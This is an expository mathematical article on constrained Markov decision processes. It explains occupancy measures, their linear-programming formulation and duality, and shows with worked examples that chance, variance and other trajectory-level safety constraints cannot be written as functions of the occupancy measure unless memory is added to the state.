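# Safety requirements that cannot be expressed as functions of the occupancy measure

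## Markov decision processes, constraints and the occupancy measure

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy et al., 2021) gives two examples: a wireless transmitter whose average radiated power must stay low to protect its users' health, and a self-driving car that must not brake or accelerate too often. Theorists usually handle such limits through the occupancy measure, a table of how often, on average, the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Average cost is linear in that table, so a search over all possible ways of behaving becomes a linear program (the maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints), which computers solve efficiently. However, some safety requirements depend on how events combine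 within one run, which the table does not record.

### States, policies and trajectories

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential choice using a finite set $S$ of states, a finite set $A$ of actions, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states and transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$. At each time $t$ the agent sees the state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, collects a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and incurs a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$. The next state then comes from $P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$. The process is called "Markov" because the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. A trajectory is the complete sequence $(s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots)$ that one run produces.

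A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A policy that never randomises is deterministic. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) follows Puterman's standard textbook in classifying policies by what they depend on. A history-dependent policy can use everything that has happened so far, $h_t=(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t)$. A Markov policy uses the current state and the time, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. Each class contains the next.

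Together with the MDP, a policy $\pi$ fixes the trajectory distribution, that is, the probability of every possible run:

$$\Pr{}^{\pi}(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_T,a_T)=\mu(s_0)\,\pi(a_0\mid h_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,\pi(a_t\mid h_t).$$

The total cost of a run, $C=\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)$, is a random variable under this distribution. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later costs less weight. With a finite horizon, it can equal 1.

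### Three occupancy measures

The number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so nobody wants to optimise over the trajectory distribution directly. The time-indexed occupancy measure is far smaller. It holds the probability of each state-action pair at each step:

$$d_t^{\pi}(s,a)=\Pr{}^{\pi}(S_t=s,\,A_t=a).$$

A problem with $H$ steps has $H$ such tables, and their sum gives the expected number of visits. When the process runs for ever, there are two usual ways to collapse the tables into one, by discounting or by long-run averaging:

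$$d_\gamma^{\pi}=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t d_t^{\pi},\qquad d_{\mathrm{avg}}^{\pi}=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}d_t^{\pi}.$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries add up to one. Undiscounted totals also work if the process ends. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines the occupancy measure this way for models in which every policy reaches a terminal state in finite expected time.

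Not every table of numbers is an occupancy measure, because the agent can only leave a state it has entered. This gives one balance equation per state, known as a flow equation:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{finite horizon:}\quad &\sum_a d_0(s',a)=\mu(s'),\quad \sum_a d_{t+1}(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,d_t(s,a)\\
\text{discounted:}\quad &\sum_a d(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a)\\
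\text{long-run average:}\quad &\sum_a d(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a),\quad \sum_{s,a}d(s,a)=1
\end{aligned}$$

All of these are linear. Together with the condition $d\ge 0$, they define a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces. Szepesvári (2020) explains in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that, in the discounted case, the points of this polytope are exactly the occupancy measures that policies can produce.

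Expected cost now takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(S_t,A_t)\Big]=\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_{s,a}d_t^{\pi}(s,a)\,c(s,a)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\langle d_\gamma^{\pi},c\rangle,$$

where $\langle d,c\rangle$ means: multiply entry by entry and add up. The first equality uses only the fact that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. That fact holds however strongly the costs at different times depend on each other, which is why the dependence can drop out of the calculation.

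### The constrained problem as a linear program

A constrained MDP (CMDP), in its standard form, asks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total costs stay within limits $b_1,\dots,b_K$. Each limit is an expected-cost constraint. In terms of occupancy the problem reads

$$\max_{d\ge0}\ \langle r,d\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle c_i,d\rangle\le(1-\gamma)\,b_i\ \ (i=1,\dots,K)\ \text{ and the flow equations.}$$

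The linear program has $|S||A|$ unknowns and $|S|+K$ constraints besides $d\ge0$. Derman (1962), in *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains*, already derived optimal control rules from linear programs. Normalising a solution $d^*$ gives the policy $\pi(a\mid s)=d^*(s,a)/\sum_{a'}d^*(s,a')$, as Tercan and Ozay (2025) explain in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. In states with no visits, any action distribution works.

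A small example shows the whole procedure. A machine starts out running. While it runs, the operator can work carefully (reward 1, no risk) or fast (reward 2, and a 50% chance that the machine is broken at the next step). A broken machine takes one step to repair, which earns nothing and costs 1, and then runs again. Let $\gamma=\tfrac12$, and write $x$, $y$ and $z$ for the normalised discounted occupancy of careful work, fast work and repair. The flow equation for the broken state is $z=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\,y=y/4$. Since the occupancies sum to one, $x=1-\tfrac54y$. Reward is then $x+2y=1+\tfrac34y$ and cost is $z=\tfrac14y$. If the normalised cost can be at most 0.1, the best choice is $y=0.4$, because reward increases with $y$.

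| Policy | $x$ (careful) | $y$ (fast) | $z$ (repair) | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always fast | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Optimal under the limit | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

Normalising gives the policy of working fast with probability $0.4/0.9=4/9$ when the machine is running. Neither deterministic policy does as well within the limit. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one may not. Bura and colleagues list this and the loss of the Bellman equation, on which dynamic programming relies, as the main differences between the two problems. The starting distribution also matters, as Tercan and Ozay stress. If the same machine starts broken, the repair in the first step alone adds 0.5 to the cost, so no policy meets the limit.

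### Why memory does not help with expected costs

Normalising the occupancy measure always yields a stationary policy. Remembering past events, for example to ease off after a breakdown, does not help an operator achieve better expected costs. This follows from a theorem that Derman and Strauch (1966) proved with constrained problems in mind in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*: for every history-dependent policy, there is a Markov policy with the same probability of each state-action pair at each time.

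The proof is a short induction. Given a history-dependent policy $\pi$, define

$$\pi'_t(a\mid s)=\Pr{}^{\pi}(A_t=a\mid S_t=s),$$

the chance that $\pi$ takes action $a$ at time $t$, averaged over all histories that end in $s$. At time 0 the two policies agree by construction. Suppose their state-action probabilities agree at time $t-1$. The distribution of the next state depends only on those probabilities and on $P$, so the state probabilities agree at time $t$. Multiplying by $\pi'_t$ gives the same state-action probabilities as well. The standard monograph on the subject, Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999, e-book 2021), has a section on "The Dominance of Markov Policies", and *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) carries the theorem over to agents whose actions take effect only after a delay.

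Suppose the operator tosses a fair coin at the start and then works either carefully forever or fast forever. Strauch and Veinott (1966), in *A property of sequential control processes*, showed that some single history-dependent policy gives the whole process the same distribution as such an initial coin toss. Here that policy chooses the first action at random, with equal probabilities, and then repeats it. The matching Markov policy works fast on a running machine with probability 1/2 at time 0, 1/3 at time 1 and 3/7 at time 2. The later probabilities are below 1/2 because a machine that is worked fast is less likely to be running. The coin-tosser's discounted occupancy is the average of the first two rows of the table, which equals the third row. The coin-tosser therefore has the same expected reward and expected cost as the operator who works fast with probability 4/9 at every step, even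 though half of the coin-tosser's runs have no breakdown.

In the discounted case, one can always convert a Markov policy to a stationary one in this way. Szepesvári shows that the occupancies of the original policy and its normalised version solve the same linear system, which has only one solution, so they are equal. For expected costs, the optimum of the linear program is therefore the optimum over all policies, including those with unlimited memory. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the same argument to replace a history-dependent policy with one that depends only on a "superstate".

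For long-run averages, the limit in the definition may not exist, for instance if a policy alternates between two actions in stretches that each last much longer than all the earlier ones combined. Derman and Strauch therefore worked with the set of all limit points, and *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does the same. Stationary policies also cannot always achieve every solution of the flow equations. In an example with two states, each with the actions "stay" and "switch", and every run starting in the same state, one solution is to spend half the time staying in one state, half the time staying in the other and no time switching. A Markov policy achieves this by switching more and more rarely, but a stationary policy either keeps switching at a positive long-run rate or ends up in one of the two states for good. This gap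 disappears under the unichain condition, which says that every deterministic stationary policy settles into a single recurrent set of states. Colaço Carr and colleagues restate the lemma that, in the unichain case, the solutions of the flow equations, the occupancy measures of stationary policies and those of all policies with well-defined frequencies are the same set.

### Convex functions of the occupancy

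The theorem matches the whole table, so it covers any objective that depends on the table alone, linear or not. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) collects many such problems. For example, an agent can imitate an expert with occupancy $d_E$ by minimising $\lVert d-d_E\rVert_2^2$, or explore an unknown environment by minimising $\sum d\log d$, which maximises entropy and so spreads the visits evenly. Both functions are convex, so any local minimum over the polytope of occupancy measures is also a global one.

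A single fixed reward function cannot replace such an objective, because some deterministic policy is optimal for any fixed reward, while maximizing entropy may require a random policy. Zahavy and colleagues instead turn the problem into a game. In each round, a "cost player" sets new rewards based on the occupancies so far, and a "policy player" solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with those rewards. The average of the occupancies approaches the optimum, with an error of order $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds for suitable players.

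For some time, the theory of learning with these objectives mostly covered problems small enough to list every state. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026) extend it to environments with a known low-dimensional structure in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. Their method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories for an error of $\varepsilon$, apart from an error due to the choice of policy class. The dependence on $\varepsilon$ is the same as for ordinary rewards. Colaço Carr and colleagues replace rewards with preferences between state-action pairs and still solve the problem exactly with a linear program of polynomial size.

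### Duality, prices and the cost of learning

Solving the problem in polynomial time depends on allowing randomised policies. Szepesvári shows that even checking whether some deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, because such a check could decide whether a graph contains a cycle that visits every vertex exactly once.

The other gain is duality. We can attach a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ to the cost and maximise $\langle r,d\rangle-\lambda(\langle c,d\rangle-b)$ without the cost constraint, where $b$ is now the normalised limit. This maximum is never below the constrained optimum, and by strong duality the two are equal at the multiplier $\lambda^*$ that minimises it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes $\lambda^*$ as a shadow price, the rate at which the optimum improves as the limit loosens. For the machine, $\lambda^*$ is 3, so each extra 0.1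 of permitted cost raises the optimal reward by 0.3.

Proofs of strong duality for convex problems usually rely on the Slater condition, which here requires a policy that satisfies the constraints with slack. A feasible linear program of this kind has strong duality without it, but in a CMDP the condition also bounds the optimal Lagrange multiplier $\lambda^*$. If some policy earns reward $\bar V$ with slack $\zeta$, then the optimum $V^*$ is at least $\bar V+\lambda^*\zeta$, so $\lambda^*\le(V^*-\bar V)/\zeta$. Careful work on the machine has slack 0.1, which gives $\lambda^*\le(1.3-1)/0.1=3$, here the exact value. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, prove strong duality for stationary policies even in cases like the two-state example, where the occupancy measures of these policies form a nonconvex set. The set lacks only some boundary points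 of the polytope, and their absence does not change the optimal value. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) builds on that result and again uses the Slater condition to bound the multiplier.

Knowing the right Lagrange multiplier is not enough to find the right policy. With a multiplier of 3, the machine's adjusted rewards are 1 for careful work, 2 for fast work and −3 for repair. Every policy then scores exactly 1, including the one that always works fast and breaks the limit. Szepesvári calls the argument that the multiplier is enough "seriously flawed". Algorithms that adjust the multiplier and the policy in turn can swing between policies that are too risky and policies that are too careful, with only the average being right. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov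 Decision Processes*, object that the usual performance bounds let a violation in one episode cancel against slack in another. Their algorithm keeps the sum of the violations, with no slack subtracted, to order $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes, but it requires a strictly feasible policy in advance.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026) show in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* that learning with constraints can require little more data than learning without them. If violations up to $\varepsilon$ are acceptable, about $|S||A|H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes suffice, which matches the lower bound for unconstrained learning up to logarithmic factors. Learning a final policy with zero violation takes about $|S||A|H^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes, where $\zeta$ is the largest slack that any policy achieves, so tighter limits require more data. Bura and colleagues' method also avoids violations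 during learning, with high probability, provided the agent starts with a policy known to be safe. A policy is "safe" here if its expected cost is within the limit, so a single episode can still exceed it.

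## When a requirement is not a function of the occupancy measure

The coin-tossing operator and the one who works fast with probability 4/9 at every step have the same occupancy measure. But over an unlimited run, the first has a 50% chance of never breaking the machine, while the second eventually breaks it with probability one. Suppose the owner requires that at least half of all runs have no breakdown. Only the first operator meets this requirement, so the owner cannot check it from the occupancy measure, which is the same for both.

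### The two-policy test

The argument works for any requirement. For a fixed MDP and class of policies, a requirement is not a function of the occupancy measure if two policies in the class have the same occupancy measure but only one meets the requirement. If no such pair exists, the requirement is a function of the occupancy measure, because we can decide whether an occupancy measure is acceptable by checking any policy in the class that produces it. Similarly, a quantity such as the probability of a breakdown is a function of the occupancy measure exactly when policies in the class with the same occupancy measure always have the same value of that quantity.

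Whether a requirement is a function of the occupancy measure can depend on which occupancy measure we use. The time-indexed measure determines all the others, so if two policies have the same time-indexed measure but only one meets the requirement, the requirement is not a function of any occupancy measure. But a requirement can be a function of the time-indexed measure without being a function of the others. For example, "no risky action at the first step" is a function of the time-indexed measure but not of the total number of visits, since an agent that takes a risk and then plays safe has the same totals as one that plays safe and then takes a risk.

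### Three policies with one occupancy measure

A small example with one state and two steps shows how much policies with the same occupancy measure can differ. At each step the agent takes either a risky action, with cost 1, or a safe action, with cost 0. Under policy A, the agent chooses an action by tossing a fair coin at the start and takes that action at both steps. Under policy B, it tosses a new coin at each step. Under policy C, it tosses a coin to choose the first action and then takes the other action at the second step.

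All three policies take a risky action with probability 1/2 at each step, so they have the same time-indexed occupancy measure, but their distributions over trajectories differ. A takes either two risks or none, B produces all four possible sequences equally often, and C always takes exactly one risk.

| | A (repeat) | B (toss again) | C (do the opposite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
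| Chance of total cost 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Chance of any risky step | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Mean cost in the worst half of runs | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Variance of total cost | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Chance of no two risky steps in a row | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |

The mean cost in the worst half of runs is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 50% level, and "no two risky steps in a row" is a simple temporal-logic property.

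Only one number is missing from the occupancy measure here, the probability $q$ that both steps are risky. Given the coin-toss probabilities, the chance of any risky step is $1-q$, the mean of the worst half is $1+2q$ and the variance is $2q$. The occupancy measure does limit $q$. If the two steps are risky with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

$$\max(0,\,p_1+p_2-1)\ \le\ q\ \le\ \min(p_1,p_2),$$

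and policies with memory can achieve every value in between. A limit $q\le\delta$ escapes for every $\delta$ below 1, because we can choose $p_1=p_2=p$ with $\delta<p\le(1+\delta)/2$, and then $q$ can be as high as $p$ or as low as $2p-1\le\delta$ (or 0). Longer problems have far more missing numbers. With one state, two actions and ten steps, the time-indexed occupancy measure has 10 free entries and the trajectory distribution has 1,023.

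The ranking of the policies also reverses depending on the requirement. If harm accumulates, as when two doses of a drug are toxic only together, C is the safest and A the most dangerous. If a single risky step causes all the harm, A is the safest because it concentrates the risk in half of the runs. The third and last rows of the table have the same numbers, but one row gives chances of success and the other chances of failure. So among policies with a given occupancy measure, no choice is cautious for every requirement. B, the only one of the three without memory, is never the best.

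B is also the policy we get by normalising the occupancy measure of A or C. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) stress in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that a policy and its stationary counterpart can produce different trajectories. In their example, an agent in a single state can continue or stop. One policy continues $n$ times and then stops, so all its runs have the same length. Its stationary counterpart stops at random. Without discounting and with $n=9$, every run of the first policy lasts ten steps, while the stationary policy stops with probability 1/10 at each step and exceeds ten steps in 35% of runs.

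Laroche and colleagues also show that the stationary counterpart can produce every finite trajectory that the original can, so normalising may add possible trajectories but never removes any. If the stationary policy never exceeds a budget, neither does the original, but the converse can fail. C never has a total cost of 2, while B does in a quarter of its runs. Solving the linear program and normalising the solution can therefore give a policy without a guarantee that another policy with the same occupancy measure has.

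### Sorting the common constraints

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines seven common forms of safety constraint and mentions several others, including limits on variance. Below, costs are non-negative and $U$ is a set of unsafe states. If the agent may use memory, the two-policy test sorts the main forms as follows.

| Constraint | Formula | Function of the occupancy measure? |
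|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t\gamma^t c(S_t,A_t)]\le b$ | Yes, linear |
| Expected cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}[c(S_t,A_t)]\le b_t$ for every $t$ | Yes, linear in the time-indexed version |
| Almost-sure limit at each step | $\Pr(c(S_t,A_t)\le b_t)=1$ for every $t$ | Yes, some time-indexed entries must be zero |
| Almost-sure limit on the total | $\Pr(\sum_t\gamma^t c(S_t,A_t)\le b)=1$ | No, unless $b=0$ |
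| Joint chance constraint | $\Pr(S_t\in U\text{ for some }t)\le\delta$ | No, unless $\delta=0$ |
| Variance of the total | $\mathrm{Var}(\sum_t\gamma^t c(S_t,A_t))\le b$ | No |

("No" means that the constraint escapes in some environments, not in all of them.)

Some constraints that must hold with probability one are functions of the occupancy measure, and others are not. An agent that must never drive above the speed limit has to avoid certain state-action pairs, and the occupancy measure shows whether it does. It does not show whether an agent stays within a tank of fuel, because whether the agent may accelerate depends on how much fuel it has already used. A joint chance constraint with $\delta=0$ is a function of the occupancy measure, since it only requires the expected number of visits to $U$ to be zero. With a positive $\delta$, it also matters whether the visits fall in the same run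 or in different ones, which the occupancy measure does not show.

### Stationary policies and what the equivalence is worth

A and C both remember the first coin toss, which a stationary policy cannot do. If the agent may only use stationary policies, any requirement that depends only on the trajectory distribution is a function of the occupancy measure. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) proves that two stationary policies in the same environment have the same occupancy measure exactly when they have the same trajectory distribution. Normalising the occupancy measure gives the action probabilities in every state that the policy visits, and these, together with the transition probabilities, determine the probability of every trajectory. The same argument applies to Markov policies if we use the time-indexed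 occupancy measure.

Subramani and colleagues use this result in comparing 17 ways to specify an objective, which they arrange in a hierarchy by the orderings of stationary policies each can express. Arbitrary functions of the occupancy measure can express exactly the same orderings as arbitrary functions of the trajectory distribution, and both are near the top. Reward machines, which are automata that store a few facts about the past and use them to set the current reward, are near the bottom.

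For stationary policies, then, every requirement on the trajectory distribution is formally a function of the occupancy measure. In practice this helps little. To begin with, the function depends on the transition probabilities. Consider two environments in which the agent has no choice at all. In one, a fair coin decides at each of two steps whether the agent is in danger. In the other, the coin decides once and the state then stays the same. The occupancy measure is 1/2 danger and 1/2 safety at each step in both cases, but the chance of ever being in danger is 3/4 in the first environment and 1/2 in the second. Expected cost has the same formula, $\langle c,d\rangle$, in every environment, so an agent can estimate it by averaging observed costs. A formula for the chance of danger has to contain the transition probabilities as well. (Requirements about what the agent could still do depend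 on them too.)

The function is also usually not convex. Give the two steps of the example separate states, so that a stationary policy can take the risk with probability $p_1$ at the first step and $p_2$ at the second. A limit on the chance of two risky steps now reads

$$p_1\,p_2\le\delta.$$

For $\delta<1/4$, this requirement allows $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ but not their midpoint $(1/2,1/2)$. Linear programming and the usual proof of strong duality no longer apply, and a local optimum may not be global.

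The failure at the midpoint is closely related to the two-policy test. If we toss a coin to choose between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, we get policy C, which never takes two risks. The stationary policy with the same occupancy measure is B, which takes two risks in a quarter of its runs. More generally, suppose a requirement limits the expected value of some function of the trajectory. Then choosing between two acceptable policies by coin toss is also acceptable. If the stationary policy with the same occupancy measure is not acceptable, the requirement is not a function of the occupancy measure when the agent may use memory.

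Some of these functions are discontinuous. Subramani and colleagues describe an environment in which the agent can stay in its starting state or leave it for good. A stationary policy that leaves with probability $\alpha$ at each step stays for ever with probability 1 if $\alpha=0$, and with probability 0 if $\alpha>0$. With $\gamma=0.9$, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.001 lowers the normalised occupancy of the starting state only from 1 to about 0.991. No finite amount of data can rule out a small enough positive $\alpha$, so an agent cannot reliably learn whether its policy has $\alpha=0$.

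Finally, the best policy may need memory. Suppose a rule in the same environment allows at most a 50% chance of ever leaving. A stationary policy leaves either never or with certainty, so it can satisfy the rule only by never leaving. An agent that tosses a coin at the start and remembers the result can leave with a probability of exactly 50%.

The two-step example also shows how much reward an agent can lose without memory. Suppose each risky action earns 1 and the probability of taking any risk at all must not exceed 0.19. Without memory, the agent does best by taking each risk with probability 0.1, since $1-0.9^2=0.19$, for an expected reward of 0.2. With memory, it can take both risks with probability 0.19 and neither otherwise, for an expected reward of 0.38. Once the agent has taken the first risk, taking the second does not increase the probability that the limit restricts.

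*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) found that when an objective combines the mean and variance of the total reward, performance typically improves strictly with each more general class of policies. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an agent that makes $k$ attempts and keeps only the best result. In some environments, history-dependent policies beat Markov ones by a constant factor, even if the Markov policies can depend on the attempt number.

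The hierarchy changes when policies can depend on history. Subramani and colleagues point out that a reward machine can give different rewards to two history-dependent policies with the same occupancy measure. For instance, a machine that gives a reward of −1 for the second of two risky steps in a row gives A, B and C average rewards of −1/2, −1/4 and 0. Reward machines can therefore express policy orderings that cannot be expressed as orderings of occupancy measures. All the impossibility results for stationary policies still hold, but several of the positive results fail or remain open.

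### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Many impossibility theorems describe the limits of reward functions, but most do not show that a requirement cannot be written as a function of the occupancy measure. There are three different claims one could make about a task, each stronger than the one before. The first is that the task has no Markov reward, meaning that no reward for single state-action pairs has an expected discounted sum that ranks policies as the task does. The second is that the task is not a linear or convex problem in the occupancy measure, which matters for computation. The third is that the task is not a function of the occupancy measure at all.

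| Task | Has a Markov reward? | Linear or convex in occupancy? | Function of occupancy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximise expected reward within an expected-cost limit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximise the smaller of two expected rewards | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the chance of two risky steps below 1/4, stationary policies only | No | No | Yes |
| The same limit, all policies | No | No | No |

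*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates a result that Abel and others proved in 2021. For some divisions of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, no Markov reward scores every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. A simple example is the requirement that a deterministic policy take different actions in two states. If actions do not affect which states the agent visits, a policy's value is a sum of one term for each state. The two acceptable policies then have the same combined value as the two unacceptable ones, so they cannot both score higher than the other two. But each of the four policies has its own occupancy measure, so the requirement is easy to check from the table.

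The ordinary constrained MDP also has no Markov reward that ranks all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a rule for combining several expected rewards has such a reward only if the rule is equivalent to a fixed weighted sum. A constraint is not equivalent to one, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets. A linear program can still solve the constrained problem. If the reward only had to make one given deterministic stationary policy optimal, a suitable reward would always exist.

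Suppose a designer wants an event to happen with probability at least one half and does not care about any excess. Subramani and colleagues show that the threshold alone prevents this preference from being expressed as the expected value of any function of whole trajectories, because maximising such a value would favour raising the probability further. If only finitely many trajectories are possible, such a preference must violate one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational choice under risk. They ask whether objectives that violate these axioms are reasonable. For a safety limit, the violation seems deliberate, because the limit is meant to separate acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour and leave the rest to the reward.

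The claims are easy to confuse, as an explanation in Skalse and Abate shows. Their list of tasks without a Markov reward includes maximising the smaller of two expected rewards. As an intuition, they suggest that the best action may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected. That is true if the objective is the smaller total within each run, but they define the task in terms of expected totals, which depend only on the occupancy measure, so some stationary policy is always optimal. In the two-step example, suppose the risky action gives one kind of reward and the safe action gives the other. The smaller of the two expected totals is 1 under A, B and C, while the expected value of the smaller total is 0, 1/2 and 1, respectively. The theorem is correct, but only the version with the minimum inside the expectation requires memory.

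### Risk aversion and transformed returns

Another theorem by Skalse and Abate bears more directly on safety. Economists often model a risk-averse agent as one that maximises the expected value of $f(G)$, where $G$ is the total discounted reward and $f$ is a concave function such as the logarithm. The theorem implies that, for discount factors of at least 1/2, we cannot train such an agent by finding a new Markov reward whose total is always $f(G)$ and then using standard algorithms. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their totals are the same up to a shift and a positive scale factor, so $f$ would have to be affine. None of the standard risk-averse functions (exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic) is.

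The paper leaves open whether its condition on the discount factor is necessary, but some condition of this kind is. For example, with three state-action pairs and $\gamma=0.1$, the rewards $(0,1,2)$ and $(0,1,3)$ rank trajectories identically. Later rewards are too small to make up for a difference at an earlier step, so the first step at which two trajectories differ decides their order. Yet no shift and rescaling turns the trajectory totals under one reward into those under the other.

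This theorem is about Markov rewards, and it does not settle whether the expected value of $f(G)$ is a function of the occupancy measure. The two-policy test does. If $f$ applies to the total cost in the example, its expected values under A, B and C are

$$\tfrac12 f(0)+\tfrac12 f(2),\qquad \tfrac14 f(0)+\tfrac12 f(1)+\tfrac14 f(2),\qquad f(1).$$

The three values are equal only if $f(1)$ is halfway between $f(0)$ and $f(2)$, so that $f$ is affine on the possible totals. For the squared cost they are 2, 1.5 and 1. As in the theorem, the result depends on whether $f$ is affine, but the conclusion here is stronger. If $f$ is not affine, no function of the occupancy measure, even a nonlinear one, can give the right answer for all three policies.

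Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped MDPs with no rewards after the agent reaches a leaf. Only one path leads to each state, so the state determines everything that has happened, and a Markov reward can produce any transformation of the original total reward. They think this has little practical use, because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the new reward would not work in a different one. However, an agent rarely needs its whole history, and a short summary can be enough. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) converts a problem with a limit that depends on the full trajectory into an ordinary constrained MDP with a larger state. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) also lets the policy depend on "trajectory parameters" in addition to the current state.

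## Adding memory to the state

A short summary can replace the whole history if the agent can update the summary at every step from the latest transition, and if the quantity that the requirement restricts depends on the past only through the summary. The expected value of that quantity is then linear in the occupancy measure of a larger MDP whose states include the summary. Researchers call this state augmentation. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) lists work since 2011 that augments the state to optimise risk measures.

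### The augmentation theorem

Let the memory start at a fixed value $m_0$ and change by a known rule:

$$M_{t+1}=u_t(M_t,S_t,A_t,S_{t+1}).$$

The pair $(S_t,M_t)$ is then the state of an enlarged MDP with the same actions and with transition probabilities

$$\tilde P_t(s',m'\mid s,m,a)=P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{m'=u_t(m,s,a,s')\},$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Let $\tilde d_t^{\pi}(s,m,a)$ be the time-indexed occupancy measure of the enlarged MDP. If a quantity $X$ has the form $\sum_t h_t(S_t,M_t,A_t)$, then for every history-dependent policy $\pi$

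$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[X]=\sum_t\sum_{s,m,a}\tilde d_t^{\pi}(s,m,a)\,h_t(s,m,a).$$

A quantity $f(M_T)$ that depends only on the final memory is a special case, with $h_T=f$ and all earlier terms zero.

The history determines the memory, so a policy that uses the memory is a history-dependent policy of the original MDP, and each trajectory has the same probability in both models. The next pair $(s',m')$ depends on the past only through the current pair and the action, so the enlarged model is an MDP. The formula then follows by linearity of expectation.

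All results for ordinary constrained MDPs now apply to limits on $\mathbb{E}[X]$. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) gives the flow equations for time-indexed occupancy measures, and these equations apply to $\tilde d$ without change. Derman and Strauch's theorem, applied to the enlarged MDP, implies that a policy that depends only on the state, the memory and the time can do as well as any other. The optimum of the linear program is therefore the optimum over all history-dependent policies.

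If $f$ is 1 for one final memory value and 0 for the rest, the formula gives the probability of that value. The distribution of the final memory is therefore linear in $\tilde d$. Carpin, Chow and Pavone (2016), in *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria*, use this to obtain the distribution of a robot's total travel time from a linear program. Quantities that are not expectations, such as the variance, also become functions of the enlarged occupancy measure, but nonlinear ones.

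### The two-step example with memory

For policies A, B and C from the two-step example, the only memory needed is the cost accumulated so far. This cost is 0 at the first step, and at the second step it is 1 if the first action was risky. The enlarged occupancy measure at the second step is as follows.

| Cost so far and second action | A (repeat) | B (toss again) | C (do the opposite) |
|---|---|---|---|
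| 0, safe | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0, risky | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1, safe | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1, risky | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

The two rows with a risky action add up to 1/2 for every policy, and the original occupancy measure records only this sum. The last row is the missing number $q$, the probability of two risky steps. The limit $q\le\delta$ is now a single linear inequality, whereas for policies without memory it was the nonconvex condition $p_1p_2\le\delta$.

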